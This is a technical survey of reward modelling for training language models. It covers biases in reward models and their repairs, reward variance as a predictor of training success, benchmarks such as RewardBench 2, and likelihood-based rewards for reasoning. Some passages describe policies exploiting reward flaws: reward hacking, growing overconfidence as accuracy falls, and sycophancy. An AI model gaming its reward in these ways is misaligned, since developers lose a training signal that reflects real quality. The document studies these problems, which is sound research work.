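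Some reward-model biases are too odd for developers to anticipate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Wang and others of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. The audit found ten features that the reward model scored favourably but a strong language model judged unfavourably, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials. However, it compared the reward model with another model rather than with people.

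### Repairs for a single bias

The simplest fix is to balance the data so that the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, this nearly removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but reward-model accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Balancing worked much better on Stack Exchange, where the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

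Another option is to subtract a length penalty during training. When Singhal and colleagues did this with PPO, the reward did not rise on two of the three datasets. Park and colleagues' version of DPO builds the penalty into the loss. Lamparth and colleagues report that, at one setting, this version lowered the win rate on Reddit summaries from about 56% to 45%. They consider the drop statistically significant, but Park and colleagues did not.

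*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two scalar heads on the same network. One head is trained to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and reinforcement learning uses only the uncorrelated head. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and produced better policies at the same answer length. Bu and others later reimplemented the method and found no advantage over an ordinary reward model, but they compared policies after equal training, not at equal length. Their own variant keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt, since some questions need long answers. A GPT-4o judge preferred the answers of the policy trained with this variant 37% of the time and those of the ordinary policy 28% of the time.

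*Counterfactual data augmentation* adds training pairs that separate a superficial feature from quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer was always the one that exaggerated the feature. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for a reward model's biases, then has GPT-4o add the favored features to rejected answers without changing their content.

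*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a broader method, CROME, that does not need a list of biases. It makes an answer better or worse in one important respect, such as accuracy, and labels the better version as preferred. It also puts two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which teaches the reward model not to give credit for bullet points when the content is irrelevant.

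Fein and colleagues instead edit a trained reward model. They average its hidden representations for hedged answers and for direct ones, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction that encodes hedging. They then remove the part of the representation that lies along this direction before the scalar head computes a score. The method reduced biases about length, hedging and answer position, but worked poorly for sycophancy and for the writing styles of particular models, which a single direction does not capture well.

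### Removing one bias can shift another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that such repairs can redirect optimisation towards another flaw in the reward, which they call *reward bias substitution*. They tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the Skywork model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They trained with four random seeds at each of three values of λ, then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and trivia questions requiring written answers (TriviaQA).

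| | Starting policy | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence ranks a correct answer above a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers changed after user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

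Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The penalty shortened answers as intended without reducing multiple-choice accuracy. But at λ = 8, the policy's stated confidence in its trivia answers was 84%, while its accuracy was 41%. Training without the penalty did not damage calibration this way. Sycophancy (last row) did not change significantly as the penalty grew.

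Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by arguing that hedging uses tokens and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so dropping a hedge can both reduce the length penalty and raise the score. The data support the finding of harm more strongly than this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growth in overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy. The researchers also did not check whether the reward depended more on confidence in the penalised policies' outputs. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

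Their theoretical result concerns how developers test repairs. A benchmark scores a fixed set of answers, but training moves the policy to different ones. In their proof, the reward is the sum of three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters. The features are uncorrelated in the benchmark, so removing length from the reward looks harmless, but they may be correlated in the policy's own outputs. The table shows how the repair changes the trained policy for four starting policies, with normally distributed features and a KL coefficient of 1.

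| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

All four cases have identical benchmark results, so no score computed on the benchmark can distinguish them, even one that uses the true quality of every answer. The developer can tell them apart by measuring both quality and the other features in the policies trained before and after the repair.

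The formal definition of substitution covers any change in another irrelevant feature when quality fails to improve, so the third case counts even though confidence fell. Confidence would rise only if it were negatively correlated with length, for example because hedging made answers longer. The proof therefore shows that benchmarks can miss harm, but not that removing one bias usually makes another worse.

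Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published fixes with five reward models, using each model to choose the best of 64 answers. A calibration method by Huang and others fits a curve of reward against length over many prompts and subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval prompts, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But the average size of the correlation among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers compared in best-of-n and GRPO, rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Answers chosen with calibration won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with those chosen without it. The other method, by Fein and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Lamparth's, improved results with four reward models and lowered the win rate to 46.2% with the fifth.

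### What the authors of the repairs can answer

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs for reward-model biases and concluded that the reported results could not rule out, for any of them, that one bias had been replaced by another. In five cases, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the only evidence comes from a retest. Another twelve repairs were reported to produce better policies, but too few other biases were measured. Tests of the remaining thirteen did not isolate the repair's effect on policy quality.

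One defence of those twelve papers is that a shift in some other feature may be acceptable if the answers are better overall. For example, DPO with CROME's reward model reached a length-controlled win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 52.4% for the unrepaired one. But a single quality measure can miss the damage. In the GRPO experiment, a developer who checked only MMLU would have seen shorter answers and no loss.

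They can also object that the GRPO experiment did not test their methods. It applied the same penalty to every token, useful or not, and the reward model came from a family already curated against length bias. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little excess to remove. A method that adjusts the role of length for each prompt might have avoided the loss of accuracy.

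Neither reply covers confidence, which none of the 30 works measured in the outputs of a trained policy. Researchers could make a first check without further training by having the original and repaired reward models each choose from the same sampled answers, then comparing the accuracy, confidence and sycophancy of their choices.

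## Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Developers choosing between reward models usually compare their *accuracy*, the share of output pairs that a model ranks in the same order as human labels or a gold reward. Benchmarks measure this on a fixed set of prompts and outputs.

Accuracy measures only whether the better output scored higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. The benchmark's outputs may also be quite different from the policy's. Several groups have therefore tested whether accuracy predicts how good the trained policy will be.

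### Reward variance

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed how quickly a policy improves under different reward models. They focus on *reward variance*, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the outputs that the policy writes for one prompt:

reward variance = average over the policy's outputs of (score − average score)²

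The variance of the scores equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled outputs. An output that the policy almost never produces hardly affects it. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so comparing reward models by variance makes sense only once their scores are on a common scale.

Their first theorem gives a minimum training time. To raise the average reward by a given amount, policy gradient training needs a time at least proportional to

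(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the maximum output length and the KL coefficient, among other things. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the proxy reward, at any level of accuracy.

When the reward model gives outputs nearly equal scores, every advantage is close to zero, so the gradient is tiny. Razin and colleagues proved that the gradient also doesn't grow quickly once training starts, because low variance keeps the higher derivatives small too.

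### Two reward models with the same ranking

Suppose a policy can write four outputs, which the gold reward ranks in the order A, B, C, D. It writes A, B and C equally often, but D only once in 1,000 attempts. The table shows two invented reward models. Both give rewards from −1 to 1 and rank all six pairs correctly. The last two columns show each output's probability times its advantage. In a very simple policy, this product determines how fast training raises or lowers the policy's own score for that output.

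| Output | Wide-gap score | Narrow-gap score | Push, wide-gap | Push, narrow-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.322 | +0.007 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.98 | −0.011 | +0.001 |
| C | −0.90 | 0.96 | −0.310 | −0.006 |
| D | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.001 | −0.002 |

The reward variance is 0.60 for the wide-gap model and 0.004 for the narrow-gap one. With the narrow-gap model, the theorem's minimum time is about five times longer, other things being equal, and the initial push towards A is 44 times weaker. Nearly all of the narrow-gap model's range separates D from the rest, although the policy already rarely produces D.

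The order reverses for a weaker policy that writes D half the time and otherwise writes A, B and C equally often. The variance is 0.98 for the narrow-gap model and 0.57 for the wide-gap one. Razin and colleagues proved that the order of two reward models can reverse like this from one policy to another, so no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

Their second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the gold reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while some very inaccurate one makes it rise quickly. The slow model is like the narrow-gap one, with even smaller gaps. A fast model could score A at 1 and the other three outputs near −1, in reverse order. It would rank only the three pairs containing A correctly, but it would push the policy strongly towards A. With a million possible outputs, such a model would rank only two pairs in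 a million correctly. The policy must still write the good output sometimes, because the time within which the theorem guarantees the rise is inversely proportional to that output's starting probability.

This doesn't affect best-of-n, because both models in the table would always select the same output. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that method.

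Scaling up the scores magnifies a weak signal, but in real training it also magnifies the noise that comes from estimating the gradient from a few samples. GRPO does this scaling automatically when it divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group containing A, B and C, it would give nearly the same advantages under both models. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards did not change their results.

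The theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps. The second theorem and the result about different policies also assume that the policy has a separate parameter for each output. In a language model, outputs share parameters, so changing the probability of one output changes many others.

### Experiments in which a proxy beat the gold reward

To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts whose answer pairs came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then used each reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy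 with RLOO. The table gives the reward models' properties at the start of training, with all scores on the same scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
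| Gold reward (ArmoRM) | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself, which had lower variance than all five trained models. With longer training on a proxy, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as in the overoptimisation experiments described earlier.

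Of the five trained reward models, the one trained on no on-policy pairs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback's outputs, so a benchmark built from such outputs would have ranked it first. But it was the least accurate on the policy's own outputs and had the lowest variance. Reward models with this combination were poor teachers and tended to cause reward hacking.

After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on the policy's outputs and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback's outputs. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations don't establish a general rule, because they come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but to make the policy learn slowly.

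A second experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and policies of up to about 3 billion. The reward model that raised the gold reward most differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most. But the gold reward didn't rise to match, because high variance helps only if the reward model ranks outputs mostly correctly, and RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate.

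Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, identify another way a proxy can train a policy better than the gold reward. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for an excellent output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else, and the policy initially produces the excellent output 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time. The push towards an output is its probability times its advantage, so at first it is 89 times stronger for the mediocre output. The policy comes to produce mostly the mediocre output and may take a very long time to switch to the excellent one. A proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1 avoids this delay. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent output is rare enough at the start.

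They found a similar problem when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When each constraint earned half a point, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one, whereas a reward given only for satisfying both could teach both. This happened in some cases where the policy initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other.

Other errors hardly affect training, such as wrong scores for outputs that the policy almost never writes. An output that scores below the policy's average also usually loses probability, even if its exact score is wrong. Shang and colleagues therefore proposed an accuracy measure that doesn't count a misranked pair as an error if the reward model scores the rejected output below that average. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, this measure usually predicted the rise in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy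 did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it still isn't a reliable guide.

### RewardBench 2 and the origin of the reward model

In a larger comparison, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found that reward model accuracy predicted results better for best-of-n than for PPO, and that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

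*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark than the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, and covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several equally good answers. In most categories the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

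The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The quality of the chosen answers, averaged over seven standard tests, had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies. But those that also started from Tulu models and were trained on prompts similar to the PPO prompts all produced policies averaging between 59.5 and 60.7, compared with 54.1 before training, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. The table shows five reward models trained with the same learning rate for one epoch. Skywork is a public collection of preference pairs, and the Tulu pairs use the same kind of prompts as the PPO training.

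| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at choosing answers, but it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Both Llama-based reward models did worse in PPO than the Tulu-based ones trained on the same data. The difference between Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is surprisingly small. Both were trained from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and use the same tokenizer, so they differ only in their later training. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty.

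The study did not establish the cause. It found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they started from, which might pull a policy towards another model's style. It is less likely that the Llama-based reward models could not judge Tulu's writing, since the best-of-16 answers also came from Tulu 3 8B SFT and these reward models chose well among them. The problem may arise only as training changes the policy's outputs, or it may come from the spacing of the scores, which best-of-n ignores. Reward variance could help test the second possibility, but the study does not report it for these runs.

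### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A developer can check a generative reward model's reasons as well as its verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first compared two such models with similar accuracy. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B had an accuracy of 74.7% and Qwen3-14B had 74.1%, and they were equally close on two other benchmarks. When each model was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

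The judges differed in their reasons. For example, a user might say that a presentation went terribly. The better answer offers comfort, and the worse one gives a clinical account of anxiety. A judge that picks the better answer for its bullet points is correct, but a policy trained on its verdicts may learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons *spurious correctness*. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, using human reviews where these existed, and then check whether the judge's reasons matched it. On HelpSteer3, the reasons did not match in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

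A judge's *fidelity score* is the share of all pairs for which both its verdict and its reasons are right. The score is 0.747 × 0.41, or about 31%, for RRM-32B and 44% for Qwen3-14B. The table shows how well accuracy and fidelity predicted the average test score of policies trained with those judges.

| Benchmark | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
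| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The contrast between accuracy and fidelity is less secure than it looks, because it appears to rest on only seven judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for most of it. For the other six, the published HelpSteer3 scores give correlations of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Checking reasons exposed the one judge that failed badly, but it was only slightly better than accuracy at ranking the rest.

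Further evidence comes from training judges on their reasons as well as their verdicts. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but spurious correctness rose from 40% to 47%. Their alternative, R-Align, rewards a correct verdict only if another model approves the reasons. Policies trained with the R-Align judge averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for the judge trained on verdicts alone and 59.1 for the untrained judge. With 8-billion-parameter judges, policies averaged 59.7 with R-Align and 57.6 with verdict-only training, which was slightly worse than the untrained judge's 58.1.

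Some of this gain may come from the extra information in Gemini's explanations, which the verdict-only judges didn't receive. The fidelity score also measures agreement with Gemini, so it could penalise a judge that reaches the right verdict by a different but valid argument. Lai and colleagues consider this a minor problem in practice, because other strong models' reasons usually pass the check. The method doesn't work for a scalar head, which gives no reasons.

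### Preferences that differ between users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two answers of good general quality, only one of which meets that user's criteria. The best model chose correctly no more than 75.94% of the time in any of the three subject areas, though the main test did not show the models the user's history.

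Scores on this test predicted the ranking of trained policies better than two earlier personalised benchmarks did, but the rank correlation was only 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-n. Ma and colleagues calculated these correlations from six reward models and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these results do not show that the scores can be used to choose a good reward model for training.

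### What to measure before training

For best-of-n, it is reasonable to choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark that resembles the intended task. For reinforcement learning, a benchmark is mainly useful for ruling out weak candidates. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train their own from the same lineage as their policy, instead of downloading the finished model.

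The remaining candidates should score outputs that the starting policy writes for the training prompts. People or a stronger judge can label some pairs of these outputs, and the developer can then measure each candidate's accuracy on those pairs. Developers can also calculate reward variance from the same scores, as long as they compare outputs within each prompt and put all the reward models on one scale. For a generative reward model, scoring the same output several times shows how much of the spread in scores is noise, and reading its reasons for a sample of pairs can reveal that it relies on formatting or length.

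Score gaps in an existing preference dataset can't replace these measurements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training open models, compared several datasets and found the widest average score gap between chosen and rejected answers in HelpSteer3. But the reward model had difficulty consistently judging the policy's own answers to HelpSteer3's complex instructions, and the final training run used prompts from HH-RLHF instead.

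No measure taken before training has proved reliable across studies, so the last step is a short training run with each of the best two or three candidates. The developer should judge these runs by human ratings or tests that played no part in the reward, because the reward can rise steadily while the policy gets worse, as it did with RRM-32B. The developer should also do this at several points during training, because some reward models that led after the first pass in Razin and colleagues' experiments fell behind later.

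## Rewarding reasoning by the likelihood of a reference answer

The likelihood reward doesn't require choosing a reward model, because it scores a chain of thought by how likely the reference answer is under the policy itself, given that chain of thought. Several groups published versions of it in the first half of 2025, most of them to extend the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1 to questions whose answers a program can't easily check.

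### One pass over the reference answer

Tang and colleagues illustrate the method with the problem of finding the c for which x² − 10x + y² + 6y + c = 0 describes a circle of radius 1. The training software appends the reference answer, 33, to the policy's chain of thought and runs the text through the policy once to get the probability of each token of that answer. If the chain of thought correctly arrives at 34 − c = 1, the policy might give 33 a probability of 0.9. If a sign error leads to 16 − c = 1, 15 becomes the likely answer, and 33 might get only 0.02. These probabilities, which are invented for illustration, would be the rewards for the two chains of thought.

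The extra pass takes little compute because the policy only reads the answer rather than generating it token by token. *NOVER* (2025), which describes one version of the method, reports that the pass takes about 5% of training time.

When the reference answer is joined to the policy's chain of thought, the tokeniser may split the characters at the join differently depending on what follows them, so the policy may have to score a token sequence that it would never generate. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid this by ending the chain of thought one character before the end of the tag that opens the answer. Training became unstable when they cut at the end of the tag instead.

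### From token probabilities to a reward

The methods differ mainly in how they combine the token probabilities. VeriFree (Zhou and colleagues) multiplies them, *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes their mean, and *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) adds up their logarithms. JEPO (Tang and colleagues) combines several chains of thought before taking the logarithm. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) later compared most of these rewards under the same conditions.

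In the table, the reference answer has T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, and P is their product.

| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T | VeriFree |
| Mean token probability | (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T | RLPR |
| Log-probability | log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T | GeneralThinker |
| Length-averaged log-probability | (log P) / T | – |
| Reasoning perplexity (lower is better) | exp(−log P / (T × N)), where N = 1 + log(length of the chain of thought) | NOVER |
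| Group log-mean | log((P₁ + P₂ + … + P_n) / n), for n chains of thought | JEPO |

The choice matters most for long answers. For example, a reference answer might have 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.70 after one chain of thought and 0.72 after another. Perplexity here means ordinary perplexity, without the factor N.

| Reward | First chain | Second chain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
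| Sequence probability | 1 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Mean token probability | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Log-probability | −71.3 | −65.7 | 5.6 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | −0.357 | −0.329 | 0.028 |
| Perplexity | 1.43 | 1.39 | −0.04 |

The second chain makes the whole answer about 280 times as likely as the first does. But if the reward is the sequence probability, RLOO's advantages are around 10⁻²⁹, so the policy learns nothing. If the reward is the log-probability instead, the two chains' rewards differ by 5.6.

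Dividing the log-probability by T, the length of the reference answer, doesn't change how the chains for one prompt rank, because they are all scored against the same answer. With RLOO, it gives prompts with long answers less weight. With GRPO, it has no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes any common factor.

The mean token probability depends much less on individual tokens than the product does. Yu and colleagues give the example of a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the mean only from 0.537 to 0.550. They consider this an advantage, since a token may be improbable only because the policy would have used a synonym. But the mean also gives little weight to an improbable token that matters, such as a "not". If one token in a 200-token answer falls from 0.9 to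 0.001, the mean drops by 0.0045 and the answer's log-probability by 6.8.

### The two parts of the gradient

A reward model's scores don't depend on the policy's parameters, but a likelihood reward does, and this adds a second part to the gradient. Let π(c) be the probability that the policy writes chain of thought c, and P(c) the probability of the reference answer after it. With the log-probability as the reward, the expected reward is

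J = Σ π(c) × log P(c)

where the sum runs over all possible chains. Both factors depend on the parameters, so the product rule gives

gradient of J = Σ [gradient of π(c)] × log P(c) + Σ π(c) × [gradient of log P(c)]

As in the derivation of REINFORCE, the gradient of π(c) equals π(c) times the gradient of log π(c). Both sums then become averages that the software can estimate from samples:

gradient of J = average over sampled chains of [log P(c) × gradient of log π(c) + gradient of log P(c)]

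The first term is an ordinary policy gradient for the reasoning, where the reward is log P(c), usually minus a baseline. The second term is the supervised fine-tuning gradient, which trains the policy to write the reference answer after the chain it sampled.

When the reward is the sequence probability, the same steps give

gradient of J = average over sampled chains of P(c) × [gradient of log π(c) + gradient of log P(c)]

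The supervised term now has a weight of P(c), which Zhou and colleagues argue is an important difference. In their example, a chain of thought concludes that there are 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. The log-probability reward still gives the supervised term full weight, so it trains the policy to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7. The sequence probability gives the term very little weight, because 6 is unlikely after that reasoning. They suspect that the full weight encourages reasoning that doesn't match the answer, but they did not test this.

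RLPR, NOVER and GeneralThinker treat the likelihood as a fixed number, like a reward model's score, and leave out the supervised term.

### Exact-match success without sampling an answer

The sequence probability has a simple interpretation. Suppose that the policy writes its own answer after chain c, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. The policy writes the reference answer with probability P(c), so the expected reward is

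P(c) × 1 + (1 − P(c)) × 0 = P(c)

VeriFree therefore has the same objective as binary verification by exact match, but it calculates the chance of success directly. If P(c) is 0.3, an exact-match check returns 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.21, while VeriFree always returns 0.3. Sampling the chain still adds noise, but sampling the answer no longer does. Zhou et al. and Tang et al. both prove that the resulting gradient estimate never has a higher variance than the one from sampled answers.

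The two objectives are the same only if exactly one text counts as correct. If the reference answer is 8/5, a good checker would also accept 1.6, but VeriFree doesn't reward the probability of 1.6. To test the effect of this, Zhou and colleagues collected several equivalent correct answers for each problem in a mathematics dataset. Training on all of them worked slightly better than training on one, so a single reference seems good enough for short mathematical answers.

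For their main experiment, they kept only the roughly 61,000 questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. They trained Qwen3 base models with VeriFree, using an RLOO baseline and no KL penalty. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, a language model that judges whether the policy's answer is equivalent to the reference. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two sets of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

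| Policy size | Test | Starting policy | Verifier model | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | MMLU-Pro | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | MMLU-Pro | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | MMLU-Pro | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 1.7 billion | SuperGPQA | 17.4% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion | SuperGPQA | 24.7% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| 8 billion | SuperGPQA | 31.0% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

VeriFree did about as well as training with the verifier, or slightly better, and didn't need a second model in memory. Removing the RLOO baseline lowered the smallest model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 3 points. The training answers were very short and the tests were multiple-choice, so these results don't show how the method would work on essays or advice.

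### Mean token probability on longer answers

Yu and colleagues wanted to train without a limit on answer length. They used 77,000 non-mathematical questions and added two steps to the mean token probability.

The first corrects for answers that are easy to guess. The software calculates the mean token probability of the reference answer when it follows the question without any reasoning, subtracts this value from the reward, and sets negative results to zero. If the mean is 0.60 without reasoning, and 0.75, 0.62, 0.50 and 0.40 after four chains of thought, the rewards are 0.15, 0.02, 0 and 0. In GRPO and RLOO, subtracting the same number from every reward for a prompt has no effect, and *NOVER* leaves out a similar step for this reason. With these algorithms, any benefit must therefore come from the cut-off at zero, which gives the same reward to every chain that doesn't raise the mean probability.

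The second step removes prompts whose rewards barely differ, because these prompts are too easy, too hard or otherwise uninformative. The threshold follows a moving average of the standard deviation of the rewards, so it adapts as training progresses.

The table shows the effect of removing each part of the method when training Qwen2.5-7B. TheoremQA and Minerva are tests of mathematics and science.

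| Training | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| RLPR | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| RLPR without the subtraction | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| RLPR without filtering | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| RLPR with sequence likelihood instead of the mean | 33.5% | 34.2% |

The policy trained with sequence likelihood as the reward ended up worse than it started. VeriFree also uses sequence probability but trains only on short answers. It reached 47.6% and 49.0% when Yu and colleagues applied it to the same starting model.

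RLPR averaged 53.6% across seven benchmarks, up from 40.9% for the starting policy. A policy trained with a rule-based check averaged 52.6%, one trained with a verifier model averaged 52.0%, and VeriFree averaged 49.4%. RLPR also outperformed the rule-based check with Llama and Gemma models, by 3.8 and 0.7 points respectively.

The team also tested the reward without any training. People marked eight answers to each of 100 questions as right or wrong, and the team measured how often each reward scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. On general questions, the figure was 61% for the rule-based check, which often rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, and 69% for the verifier model. The figure for mean token probability was at least a fifth higher than the verifier's, even when the probabilities came from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. On mathematics, the rule-based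 check already reached 95%, leaving little room for improvement.

### Averaging over chains before taking the logarithm

The log-probability reward is very low for chains that leave the reference answer unlikely. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write two chains, and the reference answer has probability 0.5 after one and 0.01 after the other. The average reward is −2.65. The policy's overall probability of giving the reference answer is 0.255, the average of the two probabilities, and its logarithm is −1.37. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average.

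Tang and colleagues want to maximise the logarithm of the overall chance. This can't be calculated exactly, because the policy could write far too many chains. Training with the log-probability reward maximises a lower bound on it, which is −2.65 in the example. JEPO uses a tighter bound, the logarithm of the average chance over n sampled chains. As n increases, this bound never gets looser, and it approaches the true value.

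JEPO calculates each chain's advantage by subtracting the logarithm of the average over the *other* chains. The supervised term also changes, because the gradient of the new bound weights each chain by its share of the total probability. The table compares the two objectives for the example, before JEPO rescales and clips the advantages.

| | Chain with 0.5 | Chain with 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Push on the reasoning, log-probability reward | +1.96 | −1.96 |
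| Push on the reasoning, JEPO | +3.24 | −0.67 |
| Share of the supervised term, log-probability reward | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the supervised term, JEPO | 98% | 2% |

JEPO penalises the poor chain much less, so the policy can try several approaches as long as one of them works. It also hardly trains the policy to write the reference answer after the poor chain. Zhou and colleagues' objection about the apples therefore applies much less to JEPO with several chains than to the log-probability reward.

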